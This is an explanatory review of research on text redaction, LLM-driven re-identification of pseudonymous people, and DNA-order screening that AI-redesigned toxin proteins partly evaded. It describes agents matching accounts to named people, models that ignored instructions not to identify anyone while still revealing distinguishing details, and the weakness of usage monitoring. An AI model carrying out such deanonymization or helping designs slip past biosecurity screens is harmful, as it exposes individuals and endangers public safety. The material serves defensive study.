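In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences that a model had drawn from their own chat histories. The participants were more often curious than distressed, although most found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable, often because it was wrong or gave a distorted picture of them. They were generally comfortable with the chatbot's provider using the inferences, but much less comfortable with advertisers or outside apps using them.

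## Testing redaction tools by whether people can still be identified

A correct guess about someone's city or occupation does not by itself reveal who they are. Re-identification, or finding out who a supposedly anonymous text is by or about, usually takes several such facts or one very specific one. Privacy laws have two tests for it, a list of items to remove and a judgment of how much risk remains.

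HIPAA, the US law on health privacy, allows two methods of de-identifying patient records. Under Safe Harbor, a hospital removes 18 types of identifier, including names, phone numbers, social security numbers, most places smaller than a state and every date tied to the patient except the year. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient. Under Expert Determination, someone with statistical training has to conclude that the risk of identification is very small and document the reasons.

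Most items on the Safe Harbor list have a recognizable form, so pattern matching and named-entity recognition can find many of them. But no pattern can detect the last item, which covers any other unique characteristic and might include an unusual occupation. The list also leaves ordinary details such as sex, race, marital status and state in the record, though together they may fit only a few people.

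The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no such list. Under Recital 26, in the law's preamble, a person is identifiable if anyone could single them out, directly or indirectly, by means "reasonably likely to be used", given the cost, the time and the available technology. Language models lower the cost, so a text that counted as anonymous ten years ago might not now. Krčo and colleagues note that Britain's data protection regulator already tells organizations to consider language models when they assess the risk of identification.

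### Personal data in EU law

In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about comments that former shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank had sent to the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks. The agency had passed some of them to the consulting firm Deloitte with codes in place of names. The Court held that whether such data is personal depends on the circumstances, such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people concerned, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data*. When the Court considered the agency's duty to tell people who would receive their data, it instead looked at the agency's own position at the time of collection, as Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) explains.

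The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted the same approach in draft guidelines in July 2026. One dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Whether a redaction tool has made a text anonymous therefore depends on who holds the text. A complaint about a late parcel might be anonymous to a university researcher but personal data for the courier, whose records show which parcels were late.

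In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data. Information would no longer be personal data for an organization that lacked reasonable means of identifying the person, according to Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*. The Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor opposed the change, and the Supervisor warned that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". In October 2026 the member states agreed to keep the existing definition, according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position, so the final text was still undecided.

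### How RAT-Bench scores a redacted text

Researchers have usually tested redaction tools by recall, the share of marked identifiers that a tool removes. Krčo and colleagues built RAT-Bench to estimate instead the risk that people can still be identified after redaction, which is closer to the test in Recital 26 of the GDPR.

The researchers started with US census survey records, which contain indirect identifiers, details that many people share but that can single someone out in combination. They used nine: state, sex, date of birth, race, marital status, education, employment status, occupation and citizenship. The survey gives only ages, so they added random days and months of birth. They then selected 100 records in which five of these details would pick the person out of the US population with a probability above 90%. They added an invented direct identifier to each record, such as a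 name, phone number or social security number, which singles someone out by itself. They used restaurants' addresses as the street addresses so that no text would point to a real home.

GPT-4.1 turned each profile into a transcript of a medical appointment, a meeting or a conversation with a chatbot. It wrote three versions:

- In the plain version, the speaker states each detail in its standard form, for example that she lives in the state of California.
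- In the odd version, she still states it, but in slang or an unusual format, such as "cali".
- In the implied version, she only gives clues, such as taking the BART, the San Francisco area's rail system, to work. These texts contain no direct identifier, because people do not normally hint at their phone numbers.

Twelve tools redacted the texts. GPT-4.1 then tried to recover the details from what was left, with the same prompt that Staab and colleagues had used on Reddit comments. Each redacted text received a risk score R:

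$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the model recovers a direct identifier} \\ \kappa & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here κ is the chance of picking the right person out of everyone in the United States who fits the indirect identifiers that the model recovered. If one other person fits them, the chance is 1/2, and if four others do, it is 1/5. The survey covers only a sample of the population, so the researchers have to estimate how many people fit. They use a method that Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye published in 2019. If each of n people has the recovered combination with probability p, the average chance of a correct pick is

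$$\kappa = \frac{1-(1-p)^n}{n\,p}$$

np is roughly the expected number of other people who fit. When it is 1, κ is 0.63, and when it is 5, κ is 0.20. RAT-Bench counts a person as re-identified if κ is above 0.2. This threshold follows a common rule for releasing data, that each person should be indistinguishable from at least four others. Some organizations are stricter and accept a risk of at most 5%.

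A tool can have high recall and still fail. Suppose a text gives ten details about a woman: her name, phone number, email address, street address, sex, race, marital status, citizenship, date of birth and occupation. One tool removes the first eight, so its recall is 80%. It leaves a date of birth that she shares with about 10,000 Americans and an occupation that one American in 10,000 has. On average, one other person will fit both, so κ is 0.63 and she counts as re-identified. A second tool removes only the four direct identifiers, the date of birth and the occupation. Its recall is 60%, but it leaves only that she is a white, married woman and a US citizen. Tens of millions of people fit that description, so κ is practically zero.

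RAT-Bench calculates these chances without searching for anyone. A real attacker would need a second source, such as a voter roll or a professional profile, to turn the details into a name. The 100 profiles also describe people who are unusually easy to single out, and each text includes several of their details in one conversation. The results are therefore a stress test, and ordinary texts would probably identify someone much less often. Some of the texts are also implausible. In one published example, a patient born in November 2025 tells the doctor about homework and bike rides. This hardly matters for testing whether a tool deletes a date of birth, but it could matter for implied details, which a model has to infer from a believable account of someone's life.

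### How the tools compared

On average across the 12 tools, 44% of the people remained identifiable when the text stated their details plainly, 69% when it stated them oddly and 28% when it only implied them. The table gives the results for some of the tools. PII Purifier and Rescriber are instructions for a language model. PII Purifier, from Anthropic's prompt library, is a short general request to remove identifying information, while Rescriber lists about 20 categories.

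| Tool | Plain | Odd | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No redaction | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Azure | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Scrubadub | 37% | 89% | 29% |
| Textwash | 39% | 55% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 with PII Purifier | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| GPT-4.1 with Rescriber | 45% | 76% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with Rescriber | 36% | 63% | 25% |
| Average of all 12 tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |

Azure, the commercial service that had left many clues in the Reddit comments, reduced the risk from details stated in the text the most, partly because it deleted so much. Presidio did much worse with details written in unusual forms, and it sometimes removed only part of a detail written in a standard form. For example, it deleted the city from one New York address but left the street, building number and ZIP code.

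In plain texts, most tools removed the direct identifiers, and most of the remaining risk came from the indirect ones. Tools often caught dates of birth, and some caught states and race, but they rarely removed more than 20% of the other indirect identifiers. When texts contained all nine indirect identifiers in plain form and no direct ones, 60% of the people remained identifiable after Presidio redacted the texts.

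When texts were oddly written, direct identifiers became the main problem for several tools that rely on named-entity recognition. Krčo and colleagues write that tools based on language models performed equally well on the odd forms, but their own figures contradict this. The share of people who remained identifiable after GPT-4.1's redaction with PII Purifier rose from 26% to 58%. Indirect identifiers do not fully explain the increase, because in a separate test with three oddly written direct identifiers and no indirect ones, GPT-4.1 left at least one identifier in 60% of the texts.

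GPT-4.1 did poorly partly because of its instructions. PII Purifier mentions names, phone numbers and addresses but not occupations or marital status. When the researchers added all 15 identifiers in the benchmark to the instructions, the share in a sample of 50 texts fell from 30% to 14% for plain details and from 56% to 42% for odd ones. It hardly changed for implied details, going from 18% to 16%.

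GPT-4.1 identified fewer people from the implied texts than from the others, even without redaction, because it often missed the clues. A better guesser would probably find more of them. Redaction also helped much less with implied details, preventing about one in eight identifications on average, compared with more than half for plain details. The best tool, GPT-4.1 with PII Purifier, prevented about two in five. Two tools that the table leaves out, UniNER and Gemini 2.5 Flash, appeared to do slightly worse than no redaction, at 37% and 33%. With only 100 texts in each group, differences this small could be due to chance.

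Redaction can delete the right word without hiding the fact. In one of the failures, a speaker says that her husband passed away two winters ago and that now it is just her and the old radio. Llama deleted "husband" and "radio", but a reader can still infer from the rest that she is a widow.

### The same test in Malaysia

In *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI*, Chew, Yao and colleagues (2026) adapted the benchmark to Malaysia. They generated artificial records from the country's 2000 census data and added local identifiers such as national identity, tax and pension fund numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the texts in Malaysian English and in Bahasa Malaysia, the national language, and later tried to identify the people in them. The researchers left the tools' settings unchanged to test how well the tools would work in a new country.

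Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, did well with the PII Purifier instruction, and only slightly worse on odd details than on plain ones. In Malaysian English, 21% of people remained identifiable from plain details and 24% from odd ones. For OpenAI Privacy Filter, a dedicated redaction tool, the figures were 18% and 59% in Malaysian English, and 42% and 83% in Bahasa Malaysia. Krčo and colleagues had also seen weaker performance outside English with Presidio, which left 48% of people identifiable from plain details in a sample of English texts, but 88% in Spanish and 86% in Chinese. Azure and GPT-4.1 each did about equally well in all three languages.

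The Malaysian results for implied details look very different from the American ones. Without redaction, 35% of the people were identifiable in the Malaysian test and 32% in the American test. Presidio reduced this to 2% in the Malaysian test but only to 30% in the American test. Haiku reduced the Malaysian figure to 7% with PII Purifier and 1% with Rescriber.

Presidio's improvement may come from the texts. It cannot come from a better tool, since both tests used Presidio. In the first Malaysian versions, the clues were so weak that the model could identify only 5% of the people, so the researchers strengthened them by hand in 61 of the 100 texts. They may have added the sort of places and names that redaction tools look for. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may also have needed different clues than GPT-4.1 did. Either way, how much redaction helps with implied details seems to depend heavily on how the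 clues are written, so the American figures should not be generalized to all implied details.

### Rewriting a text until a model guesses wrong

Staab, Vero and colleagues proposed a different approach, iterative redaction, in 2025. It uses the same ability that makes attribute inference possible:

1. One model reads the text, guesses personal attributes from a given list and explains which clues it used.
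2. A second model rewrites the text to remove or blur those clues.
3. The first model tries again on the new version, and the process repeats for a few rounds.

The second model can replace a clue with something vaguer instead of a row of asterisks. In the earlier example of the widow, it could change the whole sentence about her husband's death.

Krčo and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for both roles and varied the list of attributes. These are the shares of people who remained identifiable:

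| Attributes on the list | Plain | Odd | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 in the benchmark | 2% | 18% | 18% |
| The same 15 and ten others | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| A random five of the 15 | 44% | 64% | 22% |
| Presidio's standard list | 56% | 84% | 26% |

With a complete list, the method reduced the risk from plain details to 2%, compared with 22% for Azure. With a third of the list, the risk was 44%, higher than after a single pass by GPT-4.1 with PII Purifier, and the repeated rounds took much more computing. The method did worst with Presidio's list, probably because it consists mostly of items like account numbers and phone numbers, so the models weren't directed to address occupation or marital status. In real use, nobody can list in advance every attribute that might single out a stranger. The best results are probably also somewhat optimistic because the same model guided the rewriting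 and attacked the final text. An attack with a different model might use other clues.

Yan and colleagues tried to make the rewriting more precise. Their method, TRACE, gives the second model a step-by-step explanation of how the first model reached its guess, along with a list of the words that seem to have contributed most to it. TRACE finds these words using attention, the internal weights that determine how much a model draws on each word.

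The researchers tested TRACE on SynthPAI's artificial comments, with GPT-4o rewriting the text. GPT-4o's accuracy at guessing attributes fell from 70.6% to 33.9%, compared with 41.9% after ordinary iterative redaction. On another set of artificial comments, TRACE did no better than iterative redaction when GPT-4o rewrote the text (26.7% against 25.7%), but it did better when the weaker GPT-3.5 rewrote it (28.4% against 39.1%).

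Some attributes are hard to protect because they have few possible values. TRACE reduced Llama 2 13B's accuracy at guessing location from 73.6% to 6.9%, but reduced its accuracy at guessing gender only from 79.2% to 52.8%. The accuracy for gender is already close to chance, so further rewriting could hardly lower it.

Yan and colleagues also developed a defense that leaves the user's words unchanged and adds a short string of tokens to the end of a post to make a model refuse to guess. The software finds this string by trial and error, keeping changes that make a refusal more likely. On the second set of comments, the smallest Llama 2 model's accuracy fell from 53.7% to 1.7%. The search requires access to a model's token probabilities, so the researchers did not run it on GPT-4o or Gemini, although strings made for one open model also worked on some others. Qwen2.5, an open model, tended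 to answer even after it had begun to refuse, so they searched for strings that would make it answer incorrectly instead. All the clues remain in the post, so someone who deletes the added string or reads the comment themselves can still make the inference.

### Keeping the text useful

A tool could prevent identification by deleting all of the text, so a test of redaction also has to measure how much of the text survives. Krčo and colleagues used BLEU, the word-overlap score from the memorization research. A high score was a sign of copying in that research, but here it is desirable because it means the tool left most of the text unchanged.

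Azure had low re-identification rates but also a low BLEU score. It deleted harmless words such as "patient" and "people". In one transcript, "None for me" became "N*** for me" and "know" became "k***". This probably happened because the service flagged "one" as a number and "now" as a time, and the software then replaced those letters wherever they occurred, turning a semantic decision about one word into a string-level filter for the whole text.

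GPT-4.1 with PII Purifier removed details more selectively than Azure and had a much better BLEU score. But it had no advantage on ROUGE, a related measure of overlap, scoring 0.923 to Azure's 0.928. Neither measure reflects whether a deleted word mattered to the person who wanted to use the text.

The trade-off was worse in Bahasa Malaysia. Presidio deleted so much that little of the original text remained, with an average BLEU score of 0.17 across plain and odd texts. Even so, 52% of people were still identifiable from plain details and 28% from odd ones. Haiku with PII Purifier kept far more of the text, with an average BLEU score of 0.92, and left 20% of people identifiable from plain details and 37% from odd ones.

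Newer methods can also degrade the text. A language model judged how well TRACE preserved the comments' meaning and readability, and whether it had invented anything. In the tests against GPT models, TRACE scored 81 to 87 out of 100, compared with 88 to 92 for ordinary iterative redaction.

Another option is to replace the original text with a summary. Krčo and colleagues tested the instruction used in Clio, Anthropic's system for studying how people use its chatbot. The instruction asks a model to summarize a conversation in at most two sentences without identifying details. Only 4% of the people remained identifiable from plain or odd details and 1% from implied ones. Such summaries are enough for counting what people talk about, but they would be of little use to a doctor studying how symptoms developed.

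In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) measured how useful text remained after redaction. They redacted the patient descriptions in practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, then asked a language model to answer the questions. The model answered 69% correctly with the full descriptions and 44% without them, so a useful redacted description should keep the score near 69%.

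To measure privacy, the researchers assumed that an attacker already knows three facts about a patient and wants to learn the rest:

1. A model splits each description into single claims, such as one symptom or one habit.
2. The software picks three claims at random and rewords them, since a neighbor or relative would not know the exact text of a medical record.
3. A search program that compares meanings looks for the redacted record that best fits these claims.
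4. A model checks how much of the original description the attacker could learn from that record.

After redaction by Azure, the search found the right record 79% of the time, and 74% of the original information was still available. The exam score was 67%, almost as high as with the full text. The 74% has become the study's headline figure, but completely unredacted records scored 85% on the same measure, because the search and the scoring both make mistakes. Azure therefore reduced the information available to the attacker by only 11 percentage points.

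Iterative redaction did better. The search found the right record 54% of the time, 47% of the information remained, and the exam score was 62%. The method worked from a list of eight attributes, such as age and occupation, and did less to hide claims about anything else.

These figures measure something different from RAT-Bench's. A medical record is supposed to retain medical information, so a redaction tool that left a diagnosis in place may have done what its users wanted. The information threatens privacy only once someone connects the record to a person. Xin and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew three true facts and that the patient was in the dataset, which would fit a suspicious relative better than a stranger. The patients were exam cases, not real people, but the researchers ran the same test on real ChatGPT conversations, and Azure again left 74% of the information.

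The study also shows that a test can overstate privacy if it relies on matching words. In a second version, the simulated attacker searched for records that shared words with the three reworded facts, and the researchers measured the leak by word overlap. On this scale, where 1 means that nothing leaked, patient records redacted by Azure scored 0.73, but the unredacted records scored almost the same, 0.71. The attacker had evidently failed to find most of the right records even in the original text, because the rewording had changed the words it was searching for.

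Xin and colleagues also tested synthetic data, in which a model trained on the real records writes new ones. This left 48% of the patient information available to the attacker, with an exam score of 61%. They then added differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the result, usually by adding random noise during training. Even a very weak privacy guarantee cut the available information to 10%, but it also cut the exam score to 42%, slightly below the score with no patient description. One record generated under a stricter guarantee described a patient with a normal examination and then listed a fever, widespread tenderness and a growth in the abdomen. These records were written by GPT-2, a model from 2019, and a more capable model might produce better ones under the same guarantee.

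## Matching pseudonymous accounts to named people

To put a name to a redacted text, an attacker needs a second source that links details in the text to a name. For data in tables, such sources were cheap long before language models. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) describes buying the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20. The list gave each voter's name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex. Many states were then sharing or selling hospital records that had no names but often included ZIP code, birth date and sex. Anyone who joined the two tables on those three columns could put names to diagnoses. Cambridge had five ZIP codes, so a century of birth dates and two sexes gave 5 × 36,500 × 2 = 365,000 possible combinations for 54,805 voters, and many voters were likely to have a combination that was unique among voters.

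Sweeney estimated from 1990 census tables that ZIP code, birth date and sex would single out 87% of Americans. The figure was 53% with town instead of ZIP code, and 18% with county. Golle repeated the calculation with the 2000 census in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and got 63% for ZIP code, birth date and sex.

### Movie ratings as a fingerprint

In 2006 Netflix published 100 million movie ratings by 480,000 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. It had removed everything except the ratings and their dates, and said that even subscribers who knew all their own ratings probably could not reliably find themselves in the data.

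*Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) describes a way to find one person's record in an anonymized set of film ratings. The method scores every record by how well it fits what an attacker knows about the person's viewing. An obscure film counts for more than a blockbuster because fewer people have rated it. The method selects a record only if its score is well above the second-highest. Eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of the records, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. For 68% of the records, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough.

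Narayanan and Shmatikov used IMDb, a website where people rate films publicly, often under their real names, as a source of names. The site's terms restricted automated collection, so they tested only a few dozen users and matched two of them to Netflix records. They could not confirm either match with the person concerned, but the matches scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the next-best candidates. One of the Netflix records contained strong opinions on political and religious films that the user had not rated in public. They called this a proof of concept and did not estimate how many IMDb users they could have matched.

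The facts in such a match can all be common. In a later essay, *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) point out that 33 bits of information are enough to single out one person in the world. That is equivalent to 33 unrelated facts that each apply to half of humanity, since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion.

### Why free text was safer

A program can compare two movie ratings directly because each consists of a title, a number and a date. A forum comment about a bad commute has no such fields, so someone had to read the comments, notice the clues, work out where to look and check each candidate. Skilled investigators could do this, but it took so much time that they reserved it for important targets. Much of the protection that forum pseudonyms offered came from the time this work required.

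Language models could already infer personal attributes from people's writing with little human effort. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the models could also match pseudonymous accounts to named people. For ethical reasons, they studied 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, rather than trying to unmask people who were using pseudonyms. They used a language model to remove any detail that would lead straight to the account's owner in a web search.

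| Treatment | Details |
|---|---|
| Removed | Names, personal websites, social media handles, code repositories |
| Made vaguer | Names of projects that the user had founded |
| Kept | Institutions, locations, age and sex, interests, technical skills, local businesses, names of colleagues |

The edited profiles resemble the output of a redaction tool that removes every direct identifier and leaves the indirect ones. The researchers gave a description of each person to an agent, a language model that can search the web and decide what to look up next. The agent named the right person for 226 of the 338 users (67%), named the wrong person for 25, and gave no name for the rest, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

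The agent did worse on two small groups of Reddit users. It identified 13 of 25 academics, with five wrong answers, and 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice, with one wrong answer. Without direct identifiers, many of the career posts contained only general talk about software engineering.

Lermen and colleagues argue that the agent used clues a good investigator would have noticed, and that the main change is the price. They estimate that a person could need hours for one profile. At three hours per profile and $20 an hour, an investigator would charge $600,000 for 10,000 accounts, compared with $10,000 to $40,000 for the agent.

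### The Anthropic interviews

Researchers have also tested texts whose authors nobody had identified in advance. In December 2025, Anthropic published partly redacted transcripts of 1,250 interviews in which an AI asked people how they use AI at work. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) examined the 125 interviews with scientists, found 24 that mentioned published work, and located the publication for six of them. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. Some of the publications were dissertations, which have a single author, but a paper with several authors only narrows the search for the interviewee.

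In several of these interviews, the interviewer's follow-up questions drew out one detail after another until the combination matched only one publication. No single answer identified the project, so a filter that checked each answer separately would probably not have blocked any of them.

Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on 33 scientists who had discussed past research. It named 11 people. The researchers rejected two of the names because the transcripts contradicted them, and accepted the other nine. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews. A match was accepted only if at least three of four runs named the same person, which left 43 people, or 3.4%. The share was higher among scientists than in the general workforce. None of the three studies could confirm its matches, and agreement between runs is only partial evidence, because a model can repeat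 the same mistake.

Being identified could harm these people. According to Li, some of them doubted their own technical skills, criticized colleagues or described uses of AI that an employer or journal might not allow. Li informed Anthropic the day after the release and suggested taking the data down and asking the participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to have their transcripts published and that it had advised them to leave out identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the wording about consent on the dataset's page but had taken no further action by January 8, 2026.

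Participants may have understood the arrangement differently. The interviewer had told those in the general workforce group that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you".

### Matching thousands of accounts

An agent that searches the web can identify people, but it is hard to tell how much of its success is due to the model and how much to the search engine. Lermen and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on a fixed collection of profiles, looking for the people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. A stalker or employer who knows someone's name and wants to find their pseudonymous posts would face the same task.

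For comparison, the researchers adapted the Netflix method to 332 attributes, such as employers, cities and programming languages. Their own method first searched for accounts with profiles similar in meaning, then used language models to reason about the closest candidates and decide whether to name one. They withheld their code and data to avoid making misuse easier.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
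|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Similarity search alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search followed by reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, the percentages correspond to one person, 43 people and 445 people. Reasoning contributed most, especially at the stricter setting. Similarity search is good at reducing thousands of accounts to a short list, but the right account is often not at the top, and a high similarity score does not mean the match is correct. Two programmers with the same employer and hobbies can look almost identical until someone compares the details.

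The classical method was at a disadvantage because it was built for ratings. A fairer test used movies. The researchers took 9,781 Reddit users who had posted in both the main movie forum and smaller ones, treated the two sets of posts as separate accounts, and reduced them to film reviews. Recall at 99% precision was 0% for the classical method and 2.8% for the language models. Nearly half of the users had mentioned just one film in both sets of posts. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for these users and 48.1% for those with ten or more films in common, so the low overall figure mostly reflects how little the profiles contained.

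In a third test, the researchers split each of 5,000 Reddit users' comments into an earlier and a later account, with a one-year gap between them. The full method matched about a third of the users' earlier accounts to their later ones, from a pool of 10,000 later accounts, at 99% precision.

### How far the results apply to other people

People who link their Hacker News account to their LinkedIn profile are probably less careful about anonymity than most, and Lermen and colleagues say that the edited profiles are much easier to identify than a typical pseudonymous account. The Reddit experiments avoid this problem, but they use two halves of one person's history, which are likely to resemble each other more than two accounts that someone deliberately keeps apart.

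The researchers expect recall to be lower for other people but see no reason why a cautious method should make more wrong guesses. Whether it does depends on how many of the people have an account to find. Everyone in the LinkedIn experiment had one, whereas most people on LinkedIn have presumably never posted on Hacker News. Precision falls when few people have an account, as it does for filters when harms are rare. Suppose the method finds the right account for 45% of the people who have one and a wrong account for 0.45% of them, and matches 0.5% of the people without an account to a stranger's. Precision is then 99% if everyone has an account, but 47% if only one person in 100 has one.

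Lermen and colleagues studied this effect with the divided Reddit histories, adding 5,000 people who had no second account. They report that recall would still be about 9% at 90% precision if only one person in 10,000 had a match. But that would require wrongly matching only about one in a million of the people without a second account, and a test with 5,000 such people cannot measure an error rate that low.

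Language models may also recognize people from their training text. Lermen and colleagues found that more reasoning improved the results, so memory alone cannot explain them. Wen and Li measured memory's contribution with 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves in a Reddit question-and-answer forum, so the right answers were known. The five best setups identified 47% to 48% of the people. Without web search, three models whose weights anyone can download still identified 15% to 28%. Professors were the easiest to find and actors the hardest, probably because public indexes list a professor's field, university and publications together, while an actor shares each credit with a whole cast.

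Texts that say little about their author are much harder to trace. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, asked an agent built on GPT-4.1 to list 20 possible authors for each of 1,000 news articles. The list included the actual author for 1.2% of the articles. When the agent had a prepared database of journalists and their earlier articles, the figure rose to 78.1%.

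### Defenses

Removing names does little against these methods. Wen and Li took 143 of their artificial interviews that at least one of 12 setups had identified and masked the named entities with Presidio. At least one setup still identified 85.3% of them, and average accuracy fell only from 75.1% to 62.0%. The remaining clues were mostly ordinary phrases, such as a description of someone's role together with a project and a period of years. Replacing true details with plausible false ones reduced accuracy to 34.2% but also made the interviews inaccurate. Some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors.

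An instruction not to identify anyone reduced average accuracy further, to 21.6%, though some models largely ignored it. Gemini 3.1 Pro never gave the right name, but the name appeared in its search results for 62% of the interviews. Across all setups, 58% of the answers that withheld a name still described the person's distinguishing details. A filter that checked for names would let these descriptions through, and a reader could use them to search for the person.

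AI companies could also monitor how people use their models and block attempts at identification. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about this because the work consists of summarizing, searching and ranking, all common requests. In Wen and Li's study of the Anthropic interviews, 27 of the 43 matches also appeared when the instructions never mentioned identifying anyone. Such monitoring also does not cover models that people run on their own computers, and two of these, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, were among the five best setups in the artificial interviews.

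Websites could limit how many posts one user can download, detect automated collection and restrict bulk exports. These measures would hinder someone matching thousands of accounts more than someone investigating a single account, who needs only that account's posts. They would also come too late for many older posts. Lermen and colleagues took the comments for their divided Reddit histories from existing public archives.

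For interviews and similar datasets, the surest protection is not to publish the text. Narayanan and Shmatikov recommended in 2019 that those who release anonymized data should have to show that it cannot be linked to individuals, rather than critics having to show that it can. Even if they show this, it might not stay true for long. Li notes that some of the scientists described work that had not yet been published, and their transcripts may become identifiable once it is. Forums cannot withhold posts in the same way, because people use them to read what others write.

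Lermen told the newsletter wjamesau that users should ask whether a team of smart investigators could identify them from their posts, because if so, a language model probably could too. His co-author Joshua Swanson recommended new accounts for truly sensitive questions. The movie experiment supports that advice, since people whose two accounts had little in common were rarely matched. However, a new account offers less protection as its history grows. The method linked a third of the users whose Reddit histories were divided in two, and each half contained at least 100 comments.

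## Screening DNA orders by sequence similarity

Companies that make DNA to order also use string-level filters. A laboratory that wants to study a protein sends the company the sequence of its gene, written as a string of the letters A, C, G and T, and receives the physical DNA within days. Cells given this DNA can produce the protein. The same service could supply someone with a gene for a toxin or for part of a dangerous virus, so the companies check orders before filling them. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, call DNA synthesis a natural place for a safeguard because it turns a design on a computer into a molecule.

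### How DNA makers check an order

Screening software compares each ordered sequence with a database of sequences of concern, mostly genes from regulated pathogens and toxins. Under the usual rule, described in *Beyond sequence similarity* (Abel, Alexanian and colleagues, 2026), the software looks for the closest match in a large collection of known sequences. It flags the order if that match is a sequence of concern and clears it otherwise.

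According to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* (2026), the software compares both the DNA itself and the amino acids it encodes. Each group of three DNA letters in a gene stands for one amino acid, the building block of proteins. Most amino acids have more than one three-letter spelling, so translating the DNA into amino acids lets the software recognize a listed protein even if the DNA spells it differently.

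When an order is flagged, staff look at the match and check who the customer is, where they work and whether their stated purpose is plausible. The order can still be filled, because a customer such as a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order a gene from a virus.

Screening by similarity works well for ordinary sequences. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built a test set and sent it, without the answers, to the developers of screening tools. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) reports that every tool had a recall above 95% and classified more than 97% of the sequences correctly. Most disagreements about particular sequences came from a single tool, often because its developers defined a sequence of concern differently.

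### Why similarity stands in for function

The software measures only sequence similarity, while a protein's danger depends on what it does in the body. Similarity is usually a good clue to function because natural proteins that do the same job have often descended from a common ancestor and still share much of their sequence.

But proteins with quite different sequences can do the same job, just as two sentences can say the same thing in different words. Chan and colleagues cite a harmless example, a working green fluorescent protein that an AI model designed. Only 58% of its sequence matched the closest known fluorescent protein.

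Adding every possible variant to the list would be impractical. There are 20 common amino acids, so a short protein of 75 amino acids has 20⁷⁵ possible sequences, or about 4 × 10⁹⁷, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Abel and colleagues cite an experiment suggesting that fewer than one random sequence in 10¹¹ can perform even a simple binding task. A share of exactly one in 10¹¹ would still leave about 4 × 10⁸⁶ functional sequences.

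### The Paraphrase Project

In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann asked whether AI tools for designing proteins could exploit this gap. They used freely available tools to rewrite the sequence of a known toxin while trying to preserve its structure, a process that Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* (2025) compares to paraphrasing a sentence. Nearly all of the rewritten sequences passed screening at the participating DNA makers, according to The Tech (2025).

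The full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), followed in *Science* in October 2025. It tested four screening tools on about 76,000 computer-designed variants of 72 harmful proteins. The tools flagged nearly all of the original proteins but missed many of the variants (Science News, *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, 2025). Some tools did much better than others. Detection improved greatly after the developers updated their software.

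The best-known result is a detection rate of 97% after the update. The team's 2024 preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, explains that this is an average over the tools and counts only the variants that computer predictions rated as more likely to work like the original protein, not all 76,000. One tool could still do much worse than the average. If three tools detected 99% and a fourth detected 91%, the average would be 97%, but a DNA maker that used the fourth would miss 9% of the variants counted.

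The researchers worked only on computers and made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the variants would function. A predicted structure close to the original's makes a protein more likely to work but does not prove that it does. Both the 3% that escaped and the 97% that the tools caught may include many harmless molecules. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening* (2025), Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University took the risk seriously but called the lack of laboratory work an important limitation. Producing a useful quantity of a working toxin from a computer design takes expertise, equipment, time and money, and may not be feasible for many of the designs.

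Later laboratory work with harmless proteins supports his caution. According to *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), the results suggest that the design tools tested may not be good enough to produce proteins that both work and escape the updated software.

### Keeping the details confidential

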